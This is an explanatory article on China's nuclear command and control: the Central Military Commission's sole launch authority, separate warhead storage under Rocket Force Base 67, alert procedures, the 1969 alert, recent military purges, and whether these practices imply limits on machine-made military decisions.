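# China's centralized nuclear warhead custody and human control of nuclear launch decisions

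## China's nuclear forces and the idea of assertive control

China has had nuclear weapons since 1964. In peacetime it stores most of its warheads apart from the missiles that would carry them, and only the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces and is chaired by Xi Jinping, may order their use. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then president of the United States, affirmed that humans should control decisions on nuclear use. It is less clear whether these facts show that Beijing will not let machines make military decisions more generally.

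To answer this question, readers need to know something about China's nuclear forces and about theories of whom leaders trust with nuclear weapons. Political scientists developed those theories with human officers in mind.

### The forces

China has never published the size of its arsenal. The usual outside estimate comes from the Nuclear Notebook, a column that researchers at the Federation of American Scientists write for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate the stockpile at about 620 warheads and believe it is growing faster than that of any other nuclear-armed state. They use satellite images, official statements, parades and private conversations with officials. They also rely on the Pentagon's estimate, which was in the low 600s for 2024, because the forces visible from outside add up to more than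 600 warheads only if as many as 160 are assigned to new missile silos. Commercial satellite images have not shown how many of those silos hold missiles.

The table of forces that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) printed with the estimate lists 509 warheads for land-based missiles, 72 for submarines and 20 for bombers. The remaining 19 are for weapons still entering service. The land-based missiles belong to the Rocket Force, called the Second Artillery until the start of 2016, so more than four-fifths of the arsenal is for one service's weapons. Without the 150 warheads that the table allots to the doubtful silos, land-based missiles would still account for about four-fifths of the warheads that have a launcher. The navy has six missile submarines with twelve missiles each. The air force's nuclear role was dormant for years and has only recently been revived. Most of what outsiders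 know about Chinese nuclear command therefore concerns the Rocket Force, and it may not apply to the submarines.

Nearly all the warheads listed with a launcher in the table are in storage under Base 67, the Rocket Force organization that guards and transports them. Kristensen and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 were on missiles in January 2026.

Since its first nuclear test, China has also pledged never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and it repeated the pledge in late 2025. Outsiders argue about its exceptions. Chinese officials have said in private that a conventional attack on the country's nuclear forces might release China from the pledge, and the Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Party's survival. Kristensen and colleagues find little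 evidence that the government has departed from the policy.

No first use, whatever its limits, affects nuclear command because a state that plans only to retaliate can wait before launching. It needs warheads that survive an attack and a way to get the launch order to its forces afterwards. Pakistan, by contrast, relies on short-range nuclear weapons to deter an Indian invasion. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, Narang (2019) expects that Pakistan would have to give field units usable weapons early in a crisis.

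### Always and never

In the early 1990s, Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, supplied much of the vocabulary for studying these arrangements. He starts from two demands that every nuclear state makes of its weapons. Leaders want the weapons always to work on their order, even after a surprise attack, since an enemy who thinks they won't has a reason to strike first. They also want no weapon ever to go off by accident or without their order. Feaver (2017) called the conflict between these demands the always/never dilemma in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the US Senate. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* expresses the same demands as an engineering rule that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason.

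Measures that help meet one demand tend to make the other harder to meet. If distant commanders may fire on their own judgment, an enemy cannot disarm the country by killing its leader, but a rogue or confused commander can start a nuclear war.

Specialists use "negative control" for the assurance that no one will use a weapon without authorization, and "positive control" for the assurance that an authorized order will always take effect. Arceneaux (2015) complains in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* that writers have used the terms in several senses. In Narang's account, a force that favors positive control can still fire if the central leadership stops communicating, while one that favors negative control does nothing.

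The "never" side failed, without disaster, in August 2007. A US Air Force bomber flew from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with twelve cruise missiles under its wings. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*, the missiles were supposed to carry inert warheads. Six of them carried nuclear warheads, and nobody noticed for 36 hours, as the Center for Public Integrity recounts. No one came close to using the weapons, but custody failed because the people responsible for them did not know where they were during that time.

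China may offer an example of failure on the "always" side. Early in 2024, reporters disclosed a US intelligence finding that corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that would keep missiles from launching properly. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos in the Yumen field, in Gansu province, and judged that crews were probably repairing or replacing the lids. The evidence is indirect, but if the finding is right, the commission could have given a valid order to fire from those silos and the missiles would not have launched properly. In Feaver's phrase, the system would "fail impotent", which he contrasts with merely failing safe.

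### Assertive and delegative control

States settle the dilemma differently, and Feaver classifies their approaches by who controls the decision to use nuclear weapons and who holds the weapons. Under assertive control, political leaders keep both, and the weapons cannot be used until the leaders release them. Under delegative control, lower commanders have the weapons and can use them under set conditions. Arceneaux treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with most real arrangements in between.

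The United States moved far toward delegative control in the 1950s. In May 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in listed circumstances when there was no time to get a decision from him. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Britain's system remains delegative. Its missile submarines carry weapons that the crew can fire unaided, and a letter from the prime minister is kept in the safe in case the crew can no longer reach the government in London.

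Every nuclear state must at some point hand a usable weapon to a crew, or nobody could fire it. Narang therefore examines when a state delegates, as do Arceneaux and Feaver in *The Fulcrum of Fragility*. Britain delegates in peacetime. Narang reads the open sources as showing that China waits until very late in a war, possibly until after a nuclear strike on its own territory. Arceneaux and Feaver likewise place China among the highly assertive states.

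*Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham 2019) makes the fullest case for that judgment. Cunningham finds that Chinese leaders have put negative control ahead of positive control, and that they chose strict control when it conflicted with the survival of the missile force. An especially telling piece of evidence is that China kept storing its warheads separately even after it probably fitted them with technical locks, at some point after the early 1990s, which should have made separate storage redundant. This evidence is uncertain because little is known about the locks outside China.

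China's reasons for such assertive control are harder to establish. Arceneaux and Feaver compare several explanations with the record, and two fit. One is China's plan to use nuclear weapons late, in retaliation. The other is domestic politics, including the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution early in the program and the lasting exclusion of military organizations from nuclear decisions. Outside threats do not explain the assertive control, because China maintained it even while its forces were vulnerable to Soviet and then American attack.

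Which of the two explanations is right matters a good deal for the question about machines. Locking warheads away is evidence about whom leaders will trust if they do it because they distrust their officers. If they do it because they intend to strike second, it shows only that they see no need to launch quickly, and they might change the arrangement if they came to see one. The theory is also not a dependable guide to motives. When Arceneaux tested it on India and Pakistan in 2015, strategic pressures predicted little, and civilian control of the military had the opposite effect from the one Feaver had expected.

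### Custody, authority, information and execution

Talk of "control" over nuclear weapons runs together four things, and a machine could enter at each of them in a different way.

Custody is physical possession of the warheads. Machines can help with it by counting warheads, monitoring a vault door or preventing a weapon from being armed without the right code. None of these tasks involves deciding to fight, even if the vault is entirely automated. Such a vault would serve negative control rather well.

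Authority is the right to order the use of nuclear weapons. Narang stresses that it differs from the ability to fire them, since a submarine crew may be able to launch a missile without having permission to do so. A machine could hold authority only if leaders conferred it beforehand, much as Eisenhower did with his generals. For example, a program could be authorized to issue the launch order if sensors registered nuclear explosions on Chinese soil and the leadership did not respond. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander given authority in advance must also have everything needed to make an order look legitimate to those below him. The program would need the same. Cunningham found no evidence that Chinese leaders have given any such advance authority to officers down the chain of command.

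Leaders also rely on radars, satellites, blast detectors and the software that combines their signals to learn whether an attack is under way, where it came from and what it is aimed at. The software might classify a flash of heat as a missile launch, estimate the target and rank the possible responses. The leader would still give the order, but with only minutes to decide and no independent way to check the warning, might do little more than agree with it. Software that gathers or filters information or recommends responses is called decision support, but it can greatly influence the decision. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) considers it increasingly uncertain how far states are building artificial intelligence into nuclear command and communications.

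Execution covers everything between the order and the explosion: sending the order, checking that it is genuine, fitting the warhead to the missile (called mating), aiming and firing. China began automating parts of this process long ago, so its idea of human control must allow for some automation. After 1973 the commission and the General Staff decided that the missile force would develop an automated command system. By the early 2000s, Cunningham writes, headquarters could use it to send orders to mobile missile units, skip levels in the chain of command and watch launch preparations on live video. The same network merges intelligence for commanders, so it also belongs partly under information.

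An automatic device strengthens negative control if it can only stop a launch, and weakens it if it can start one. Arceneaux and Feaver quote an account by the historians John Lewis and Xue Litai in which a Chinese launch aborts automatically if any step fails verification. Feaver told the Senate that it had been possible for decades to remove people from the launch sequence altogether, and that every generation of strategic leaders had understood that doing so would be "foolhardy in the extreme".

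"Autonomous" may describe a system that concludes on its own that an attack has begun, one that has the authority to order a response, or one that executes a human order without a crew. Someone who says China would not accept autonomous nuclear decisions might be ruling out any of the three.

Storing warheads apart from their missiles prevents a program from launching them automatically, because people first have to bring the two together. This barrier lasts only as long as the separation does, and it does not limit the software that advises leaders on whether to end the separation. The 2024 affirmation does cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not define human control. On one reading, a leader who approves a strike because of a machine's mistaken warning has still controlled the decision.

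### The inference in steps

Set out in full, the argument from China's nuclear arrangements to its views on military machines needs the following steps.

1. Only the commission can order nuclear use, and in peacetime it keeps nearly all warheads apart from their missiles.
2. It does so mainly because it refuses to risk anyone using a nuclear weapon without its order, and not merely because a retaliatory force can afford the delay.
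3. The refusal would hold under pressure, with warheads on missiles and minutes in which to decide.
4. Leaders who refuse to trust officers with the decision will refuse to trust machines with it too.
5. The 2024 affirmation expresses the same refusal, and it covers the information leaders rely on and the execution of their orders as well as the authority to give them.
6. What Beijing refuses for nuclear weapons it refuses for its other forces.
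7. Therefore Beijing will not let machines make military decisions.

The first three steps concern people, places and timing, and machines come in only at the fourth and fifth. Those two overlap, because if the affirmation were specific and binding enough, nobody would need to guess how China would treat machines from how it treats officers. Step 6 is needed in either case, since the stored warheads and the affirmation both concern only nuclear weapons. The more modest conclusion that Beijing intends a person to give the order for nuclear use would not need step 6. It could be true even if Chinese leaders were content for software to be the main influence on that person's decision.

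## Who can order a Chinese nuclear launch

The claim that only the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear strike rests on a fairly small number of documents. China does not publish the regulations governing launch orders, and the legal framework behind the system remains unknown. Outsiders know of the regulations from textbooks for the missile force, histories by officers who served in it, and official dictionaries and encyclopedias. These sources consistently identify the commission as the institution that gives the order, but they contain much less information about which people within it have to agree.

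### The 1967 regulations

The oldest known rule dates from 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test and a year after the founding of the Second Artillery. Regulations the commission issued that year placed the new force's development, deployments, movements and operations under its direct control. Cunningham, who found this account in a Chinese history of the force published in 2016, notes that the commission ran the rest of the military through regional commands. Orders to the missile force bypassed regional commanders, going from the commission to the Second Artillery's headquarters, then to a missile base, then to a battalion. By 2004, the chain of command also included a launch company below the battalion.

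For a long time the force could not operate as the regulations prescribed. The Cultural Revolution delayed the communications it needed, and Chinese strategists and missile officers generally say it could not launch nuclear weapons without help from other units until 1984. In *Peoples Republic of China*, a study written as the first missiles were entering service, US intelligence analysts judged that command procedures were still being developed. They had learned very little about the Second Artillery since first identifying it in 1967.

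China also had no nuclear strategy at the time, according to *Making China's nuclear war plan* (Lewis and Xue, 2012). In the 1980s the Second Artillery put Major General Li Lijing in charge of studying how the force should fight, and he reported that there was no strategy to work from. Some 50 or 60 experts met in Beijing through much of 1987 to draft one, and the commission took two more years to approve it. Chinese leaders had therefore decided who would order a nuclear launch about two decades before they approved a strategy for using the weapons.

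This sequence slightly favors domestic politics over a plan to retaliate late as the explanation for China's assertive control. China's leaders had no detailed plan for retaliation in 1967, so they cannot have based their arrangement on one. But they had already pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and that pledge alone may have been enough for them to conclude that they would not need to launch quickly.

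Later doctrine kept the rule. Lewis and Xue describe six layers of Chinese thinking on nuclear war, from the general military guideline at the top to operational regulations for missile units at the bottom. Under one of the fifth layer's five principles for using the nuclear force, only the commission may decide on and direct the use of nuclear missiles, and the missile force must carry out its orders "strictly and correctly". As they report it, this principle has no exception for a commander who has lost contact with Beijing.

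A similar rule covers the force's conventional missiles, which only the commission may release. Cunningham also finds that Chinese leaders have tended to keep strict control of both nuclear and conventional strategic weapons. After release, however, a regional commander can direct conventional missile brigades as part of a wider campaign, while nuclear units answer only to the commission. The leadership thus reserves the decision to begin using conventional missiles but lets others manage much of the fighting. This gives a little support to the idea that Beijing's nuclear practices carry over to other forces, but only for the opening decision and only for weapons that could widen a war.

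### From the commission to a launch crew

Lewis and Xue also describe in detail how a launch order would travel. They wrote before the 2015–2016 reorganization, which renamed the missile force and replaced the General Staff, so they are a better guide to the logic of the procedure than to the offices now involved. In their account, the force moves through four levels of alert.

| Alert level | What intelligence must show | What the missile force does |
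|---|---|---|
| Standing | An attack is possible but unlikely | Keeps up its daily routine |
| Class 3 | An attack is probable | Speeds up launch preparations and tightens security at its bases |
| Class 2 | An attack is under way, and leaders have not yet chosen a response | Brings all bases to maximum readiness, with their air defense and ground units |
| Class 1 | Secret; the trigger might be a conventional attack on silos or command posts | Makes selected bases ready to fire and waits |

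To raise the alert to Class 3 or Class 2, the commission first issues a preparatory order that briefly describes the enemy and gives the unit its mission, a schedule of preparations, and a time and place. A formal order then confirms it. In a confirmed emergency, the commission can skip the preparatory order and go directly to Class 1 with a formal order.

Class 1 allows the commanders of the selected bases to fire, but only after a separate firing order arrives. That order also has two parts. The first tells mobile units when to leave their storage caves for surveyed launch sites and tells silo crews to run their inspections. The second releases the missiles, and its contents are said to be the most closely held secret in the war plan. A strike that passed through every stage would need about seven messages from the commission, while the emergency route would need three. Requiring more messages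 gives the leadership more chances to stop a launch, but it also gives an enemy more chances to cut communications.

Cunningham describes three levels of alert, while Lewis and Xue describe four. Her numbering rises with readiness, so the first level is peacetime. These differences matter little for the question of authority, because in both accounts the order to raise the alert comes from the top leadership. Cunningham adds that warheads may leave central storage only after such an order.

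She believes that since the reorganization, an order would probably go from the commission to its Joint Operations Command Center and on to the Rocket Force's headquarters in Beijing. From there it would pass down through base, brigade and battalion to a launch company. *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 textbook for the force, says headquarters can skip levels so that it keeps command of units whose base an enemy has destroyed. If every communications link fails, officers are to carry the orders to the missile units in person.

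The same function would let Beijing bypass a base commander it did not trust, although nothing in Cunningham's account of the textbook suggests that the function's designers intended this. The officers between headquarters and the launch company are therefore less necessary to a launch than the chain of command implies, but the launch crew is still necessary.

It is hard to judge how well this would work in a war. Lewis and Xue report hardened bunkers with their own power, command posts on aircraft and trucks, and a communications system built to work through hundreds of meters of rock. Much of this information comes from Chinese military writers, who have reasons to sound confident. Cunningham notes that crews staff the reserve and rear command posts only after the alert level rises, so these posts would be empty in a surprise attack. She also cites Chinese media reports of missile units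 that postponed exercises until their best people were available or the weather was good.

Less is known about authentication than about any other part of the procedure. Lewis and Xue mention encoded orders, but outsiders know little about the personnel rules that guard against unauthorized use. In the 1990s, scientists from the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads, asked the United States for help with technical locks but received none. Cunningham thinks China probably developed its own locks, had Russian help, or both.

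The request is decent evidence that Chinese weapons scientists wanted locks, but it does not establish who would hold the codes. If the commission holds them, a crew with a mated missile could not fire it without the commission. If the Rocket Force's headquarters or the crew holds them, the rule that only the commission can order a launch depends on officers obeying it, as they are trained to do.

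### Xi, the commission and the Politburo

The sources conflict on who makes the decision at the top. The doctrinal principle mentions only the commission. Cunningham, relying on a 2015 book from a Chinese military press, writes that an alert and a launch each require authorization from both the commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the Communist Party. In Lewis and Xue's sequence, the two bodies consult during a Class 2 alert. By Class 1, the Standing Committee has decided on a nuclear response and passed its authority to the commission, which completes the target plan with the committee's general approval and issues the order.

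These accounts can be reconciled if "alone" in the principle excludes other soldiers but not the Party's leaders. The Standing Committee would then decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the commission would decide how. That reading is plausible, but it is unclear whether the Standing Committee votes, whether it could refuse the general secretary, and what would happen if it had no time to meet. An early-warning counterstrike, launched before the enemy's warheads land, might leave only minutes to decide.

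Xi Jinping leads both the Politburo Standing Committee and the Central Military Commission. Under China's constitution, the commission's chairman has overall responsibility for its work, which suggests that the other members advise him and do not outvote him. The public record therefore does not rule out a launch decision by Xi alone, but it also does not establish that his order alone would be sufficient. This uncertainty may make little difference in practice, because a duty officer who received a properly coded order in the chairman's name presumably could not check whether the Standing Committee had met.

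There is good evidence that nobody below the Central Military Commission may order a launch, but the evidence that the commission decides as a group is weak, and was weak even when it had all its members.

### The alert of October 1969

China is known to have put its nuclear missiles on alert only once, and historians still disagree about whether the country's leader approved the alert.

In early 1969, Chinese troops attacked Soviet forces on a disputed stretch of the border. The Soviet Union counterattacked, massed troops and, in August, made nuclear threats. On October 17, Marshal Lin Biao, Mao Zedong's chosen successor, who ran the military's daily affairs, put all the armed forces on alert and dispersed China's leaders around the country. His instruction became known as the No. 1 Order.

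Cunningham warns that there is very little reliable information about the missile force's part in this or about Lin's intentions. Lewis and Xue wrote in a 2006 book that the order explicitly put the missile force on alert. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, has pointed out that the force was too weak to matter and that its DF-2 missile could not have reached a Soviet city. Lewis and Xue later wrote that China's few weapons did deter Moscow from a limited strike that year, and that Mao knew it. Both views could be right if Soviet leaders were unsure what China had.

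The dispute over whether Mao approved the No. 1 Order is harder to settle because politics has shaped the evidence. After Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing China in 1971, the Party accused him of having plotted a coup, and official accounts treated the order as a rehearsal for it. Some later historians believe Lin had reported the alert to Mao and was doing roughly what Mao wanted.

If the official version is correct and Lin acted without approval, the 1967 regulations did not stop him, even though they were in force. As the commission's leading vice chairman, he could issue what looked like an order from the commission, and the officers who received it had little reason to question it. The regulations kept regional commanders away from the missiles but did not protect against unauthorized orders from someone near the top. Storing warheads separately would not help much either if the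 same person could order their release.

China's strict nuclear control probably did not begin with leaders reacting to a subordinate's actions in this episode, since the regulations came two years earlier. Cunningham instead finds a lesson about positive control in accounts of the crisis. Soviet jamming reportedly cut off some front-line units from their superiors, and the Chinese military is said to have learned how vulnerable its communications would be in a war.

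### The purges since 2023

The commission that took office in 2022 had seven members. It now has two.

The removals began in the Rocket Force in July 2023, when Xi replaced its commander and political commissar at the same time with officers from the navy and the air force. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) traces the start of the crackdown to corruption, including in the force's purchasing. Two former defense ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, have since received suspended death sentences for graft. Wei had earlier commanded the missile force, and Li had run the military's weapons procurement.

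Li was also the first of the seven to lose his seat on the commission. Miao Hua, who oversaw political work in the armed forces, and He Weidong, one of the two vice chairmen, lost theirs in 2025. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of the Joint Staff Department. The investigation of Zhang surprised many observers because analysts had long regarded him as Xi's closest ally in the military. Zhang's and Xi's fathers had been close friends, and Zhang was the most senior officer with combat experience, which he gained in the 1979 war with Vietnam.

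The formal steps took most of the year. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that on August 28 the two men lost their places on the state commission, a parallel government body that normally has the same members as the Party one. On September 21 the Politburo approved the commission's reports on their cases, and both were expelled from the Party and the military. The official notice, Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), attributes the decision to serious violations of discipline and law but gives no details. Two days later an editorial in the PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, accused them of contributing to "political and corruption problems" that undermined the Party's absolute leadership over the military.

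At a four-day meeting in late October, the Party's Central Committee confirmed the removals and promoted General Zhang Shengmin, the remaining vice chairman, to the Politburo. The Politburo had no military member until then, and Zhang is the only member of the commission besides Xi (Wu 2026, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*). In early November, after 33 Party expulsions on October 29, Mann (2026) counted two of the commission's seven seats filled in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*.

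Xi has filled lower-ranking posts faster. In July he promoted two officers to general and gave one, apparently the veteran investigator Zhang Shuguang, the military's top anti-corruption job, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026). Observers quoted in CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) thought new generals had taken over key commands by August, but acting or unconfirmed officers still held many other senior posts. James Char, a Singapore-based scholar of the Chinese military, told The Straits Times he did not expect a full commission before the Party congress in late 2027.

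### Deciding with two members

A commission of two can hardly be a collective body, especially when one member chairs it and can have the other investigated. But the purges may have changed the launch decision less than the smaller membership would imply. If Xi could already decide alone or with the Standing Committee, the five missing members had no veto to lose. He has lost their advice, however. Liu headed the successor to the General Staff, through which, according to Lewis and Xue, every nuclear order passes. He would have been an obvious person to tell Xi what the missile force could and could not do, and Zhang Youxia could have told him what a war was like.

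The remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, comes from a different line of work; Wu describes him as holding a post in the body that oversees military discipline. Others can brief Xi on operations, and the department has staff officers whatever has happened to its chief. But outsiders cannot measure whether acting officers, who have watched their predecessors disappear, would tell Xi that a warning looked doubtful or a plan was unsound. Their willingness to do so affects human control, because a leader who hears no disagreement from people has fewer ways to catch mistakes in the information from his sensors and software.

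The vacancies matter more if Xi cannot be reached. China has no publicly known line of succession for nuclear orders and apparently no officers with advance authority to give them. On paper, the sole vice chairman is the obvious person to act, as Lin was in 1969. The command center might accept his order as valid, or he might need the Standing Committee. Its other members could still meet if they were alive and in contact, and they could appoint a new chairman. If an attack had killed or cut off all these people, nobody could lawfully send the firing order under the published procedure, and the missiles would not be launched.

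A larger commission would give some protection against this because its members could disperse, as China's leaders did in October 1969. Two people are easier to find, and an enemy might hope to prevent a Chinese nuclear launch by killing both. But the enemy could not be sure this would work, because the Standing Committee might have made secret arrangements for succession. Such secrecy has some deterrent value.

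Xi seems to accept the risk, since the October meeting could have filled the empty seats but did not. He may think a nuclear attack on Beijing is too unlikely to guide his appointments, consider the candidates unsuitable, or prefer to wait until the congress. He could also fill the seats quickly in a crisis, with enough warning.

### Corruption and distrust

The purges lend some support to the view that China keeps its warheads locked away because Xi distrusts his officers. In 2023 he chose the Rocket Force's new leaders from outside it, which suggests that he doubted the people who had risen within it. The charges against Zhang and Liu concern loyalty as well as money. The Straits Times reports that the campaign has become more political over time, and that some analysts see it as a reminder that the military exists to serve the Party first.

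Corruption nevertheless explains a good deal on its own. The early cases grew out of purchasing, where officers handle enormous sums with little outside scrutiny. If the US finding about faulty silo lids is right, it is evidence from outside China that the theft was real and had damaged the missiles. Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defense official, says that removing corrupt officers makes the forces more effective in combat. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Ruby Osman, an analyst at the Tony Blair Institute in London, interprets Xi's motives similarly. She thinks he considers disruption now worth accepting for discipline and readiness later. Wu quotes another analyst, Mingda Qiu of the Eurasia Group, who expects the anti-corruption drive to be permanent.

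Strict warhead custody serves negative control, which means preventing unauthorized launches. A leader who removes officers because their missiles may not work is worried about positive control, which means ensuring that weapons launch when ordered. A purge could serve both purposes, and the official notices do not help to distinguish them, because the Party usually accuses officers of disloyalty and corruption together and publishes little evidence for either.

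A leader can also distrust his generals for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. A general with a large personal following threatens a Party leader whether or not he has access to a warhead. The published accusations concern the Party's control of the military, and none of those against Zhang and Liu mentions the handling or use of nuclear weapons. Xi could believe that his generals were building factions, selling promotions and lying about readiness, and still be confident that none of them would start a nuclear war. Whether such a leader would trust machines is a separate question. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suspects that the military newspaper's assurance that AI can't replace commanders may no longer hold.

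The purges also cannot explain the origin of the arrangement, which is 45 years older than Xi's leadership. At most, they could show that an old motive persists. If Xi had come to fear that Rocket Force officers might fire without permission, he would have had good reason after 2023 to take back any warheads already on missiles. But Kristensen and colleagues estimate that some were on missiles in January 2026, two and a half years after he removed the force's leaders and in the same month that the investigation of Zhang became public. This suggests that unauthorized launch is not his chief fear, though the estimate is uncertain and locks whose codes only the commission held would make the risk easier to accept.

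## Where warheads are kept and how they reach missiles

China keeps its stored warheads in tunnels under the Qinling Mountains of Shaanxi province, in central China, and in smaller depots nearer the missile units. Base 67, which looks after the warheads, is part of the Rocket Force, the service that would fire most of China's nuclear weapons. Custody is centralized, but no civilian ministry or Party agency holds the warheads.

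### Evidence from unit numbers and euphemisms

Most public knowledge of this system comes from a few people who read Chinese military publications closely. In 2010 Mark Stokes, a former US attaché in Beijing, wrote a report on it for the Project 2049 Institute, a research group that he directed. *China's Central Nuke Storage ID'd* (Minnick, 2010) recounts how Stokes used Chinese-language literature by the military and other state bodies to locate the main store. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2010), in *China's Centralized Warhead Storage*, found the general picture unsurprising but the detail "jaw-dropping". In March 2026 Matthew Bruzzese extended this work in a study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center.

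The method depends on the habits of Chinese military writing. In public, units use five-digit numbers instead of their real names. Base 67, then called Base 22, used 96401. If a newspaper prints such a number next to a town, a job or a commendation, a researcher can begin to locate the unit and work out what it does. Writers in the military press also avoid the word "warhead". They may write instead that soldiers guarded or escorted a "national treasure", and the units that handle warheads are called "equipment inspection" units.

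A researcher who uses this material can make a mistake in recognizing the euphemism, matching the number to the right unit, or assuming that the story is accurate and still current. A "national treasure" on a train might be a warhead or a training copy of one, and the article would probably read the same either way. Military newspapers also exist partly to praise soldiers, so they are better evidence that a unit practices a task than that it does the task well.

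The largest gap in the evidence is the three new silo fields, where Bruzzese found almost nothing. The fields have 320 silos in total and may account for about a quarter of China's warheads. The evidence on custody is therefore stronger for the older units than for the silo fields, where the practice is most likely to have changed. The lack of evidence might mean that censors are especially strict about the silos, or that crews there have not yet handled many warheads.

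The studies are also not independent, since Bruzzese built on Stokes. Kristensen and colleagues warn that reports on China's forces often repeat each other's estimates without the reader knowing it. The Pentagon offers some separate support. In 2024 it described part of the Chinese force as being in a peacetime status, with launchers, missiles and warheads all kept apart. It presumably has its own intelligence, though it seldom publishes the evidence behind such statements.

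### Base 67 and the missile force

Bruzzese dates the organization to 1958, six years before China's first nuclear test and eight years before the founding of the missile force. At first it reported directly to the commission. In *China's Nuclear Warhead Inventory*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Stokes (2012) instead put its founding in the mid-1960s, next to the original warhead factory in Qinghai province. He placed it under the state commission for defense science and industry, which did not have the name he gives until 1982, so he presumably meant its predecessor. The two accounts might describe different stages of one organization's growth.

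Stokes and Bruzzese agree that the organization then moved to the Qinling Mountains, in 1969 according to Bruzzese, and later came under the missile force. Stokes dates this transfer to 1979 and Bruzzese to 1980. In 2017, after the wider military reorganization, Base 22 became Base 67.

For more than a decade, the missile force did not hold the warheads for its own missiles. When Lin Biao put the armed forces on alert in October 1969, any missile unit that wanted a warhead would have had to get it from an organization outside its chain of command. If that organization reported to the commission, as Bruzzese says, this would not have hindered Lin much, because he was running the commission's daily business.

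Chinese leaders gave the warheads to the missile force about five years before it could launch nuclear weapons without help from other units. They most likely wanted an effective missile force, which could not work well if another organization controlled its warheads. The transfer counts against the view that they store warheads separately because they distrust missile officers in particular, since leaders with that fear would have had good reason to leave the warheads where they were.

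The military controls China's warhead stockpile, but foreign specialists long misunderstood this. Stokes told Minnick that many people in the US arms control community seemed to assume that civilians controlled it, perhaps because the Chinese they met were civilians. Kristensen and colleagues may partly reflect the same assumption when they say Xi's purges make it unlikely that warheads would be "handed over to the military" in normal times. Base 67 is already part of the military, so the remark makes sense only if "the military" means the missile brigades.

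The generals whom Xi removed from the top of the Rocket Force in 2023 had commanded Base 67 as well as the brigades. Leaving warheads in the central store would keep them from a disloyal brigade commander, but the Rocket Force would still control them. If Xi distrusted the whole service, he could give the warheads to another organization, as Soviet leaders for a time gave theirs to the KGB, but there is no public sign that he has.

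The division may be sharper for weapons that other services would use. In the 2010 report, which Lewis quotes, Stokes judged that the missile force also appeared to manage warheads for the air force and navy. If it still does, a bomber crew would have to get its weapon from another service, while a missile crew gets one from another part of its own. Cunningham could not establish what role the navy has in handling warheads for its submarines, which cannot collect warheads from a depot once at sea.

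### From the central store to a launcher

The Rocket Force has nine numbered bases, which are large organizations rather than single sites. Six of them command missile brigades in different parts of the country. Base 67 runs the warhead stockpile, Base 68 maintains infrastructure, and Base 69 probably handles training and tests. Kristensen and colleagues count about 45 brigades with missile launchers, of which about 34 have nuclear-capable missiles or are converting to them. Base 67 and the six regional bases therefore supply warheads to those 34 or so brigades.

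The commander of Base 67 has the same rank as the commanders of the missile bases, so he does not have to obey them. According to Cunningham, he may send warheads to missile units only after the country's leaders have ordered a higher alert. Trains and trucks then carry the warheads from the store in Shaanxi to one of the six regional bases, and Stokes adds that some go by air. The regional bases have headquarters as far apart as Liaoning in the northeast and Yunnan in the southwest, both more than a thousand kilometers from the store.

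At each regional base, an equipment inspection unit takes over the warheads and stores and manages them for the brigades in its area. In 2012 Stokes described each of these units as a regiment with at least three main sites, each with up to seven smaller facilities. With three sites per unit, that makes up to 21 possible storage places for each base and 126 for all six. The usual estimate of the arsenal at the time was 240 warheads, most of them in the central store. An internal account from the missile force described the number in each regional depot as minimal, so many of the 126 places must have been empty or nearly empty.

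The warhead then moves from the inspection unit to a brigade. Stokes thought the whole system depended heavily on transport regiments under the headquarters of the regional missile base. Kristensen and colleagues, following Bruzzese, write that the inspection units arrange each transfer with "logistical support" regiments, which may carry the warheads. These could be the transport regiments Stokes described, under a newer name.

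In Stokes's reconstruction, a typical brigade had six launch battalions of two companies each, with one launcher per company. A separate battalion ran the brigade's underground depot, checked the missiles and fitted the warheads to them. The brigade's soldiers trained to fire nuclear missiles, but the warheads were not on its permanent equipment list and belonged to another organization in peacetime.

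Bruzzese instead thinks that mating happens at the regional base level for most brigades, and that at the new silo fields the brigade's own people do it on site. Practice may have changed between 2012 and 2026, or one of the two accounts may rest on a misreading of thin evidence. The exception for silos makes practical sense because a missile in a silo can't be driven to a depot as a mobile missile can, so the warhead must be brought to it. On his account, soldiers at the silo fields also handle warheads that most brigades would receive already fitted to missiles. After mating, the launch crew has a usable weapon but must still wait for the firing order.

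Accounts differ on how often warheads travel. According to Cunningham, they leave the central store for missile units only in a crisis. Stokes described regular peacetime traffic between the store and the missile bases, with some warheads going on to brigades for training. Both accounts could be right if routine shipments usually stop at the regional depots and training is an exception to Cunningham's rule. Kristensen and colleagues consider it possible but uncertain that crews put real warheads on a few land-based missiles during exercises.

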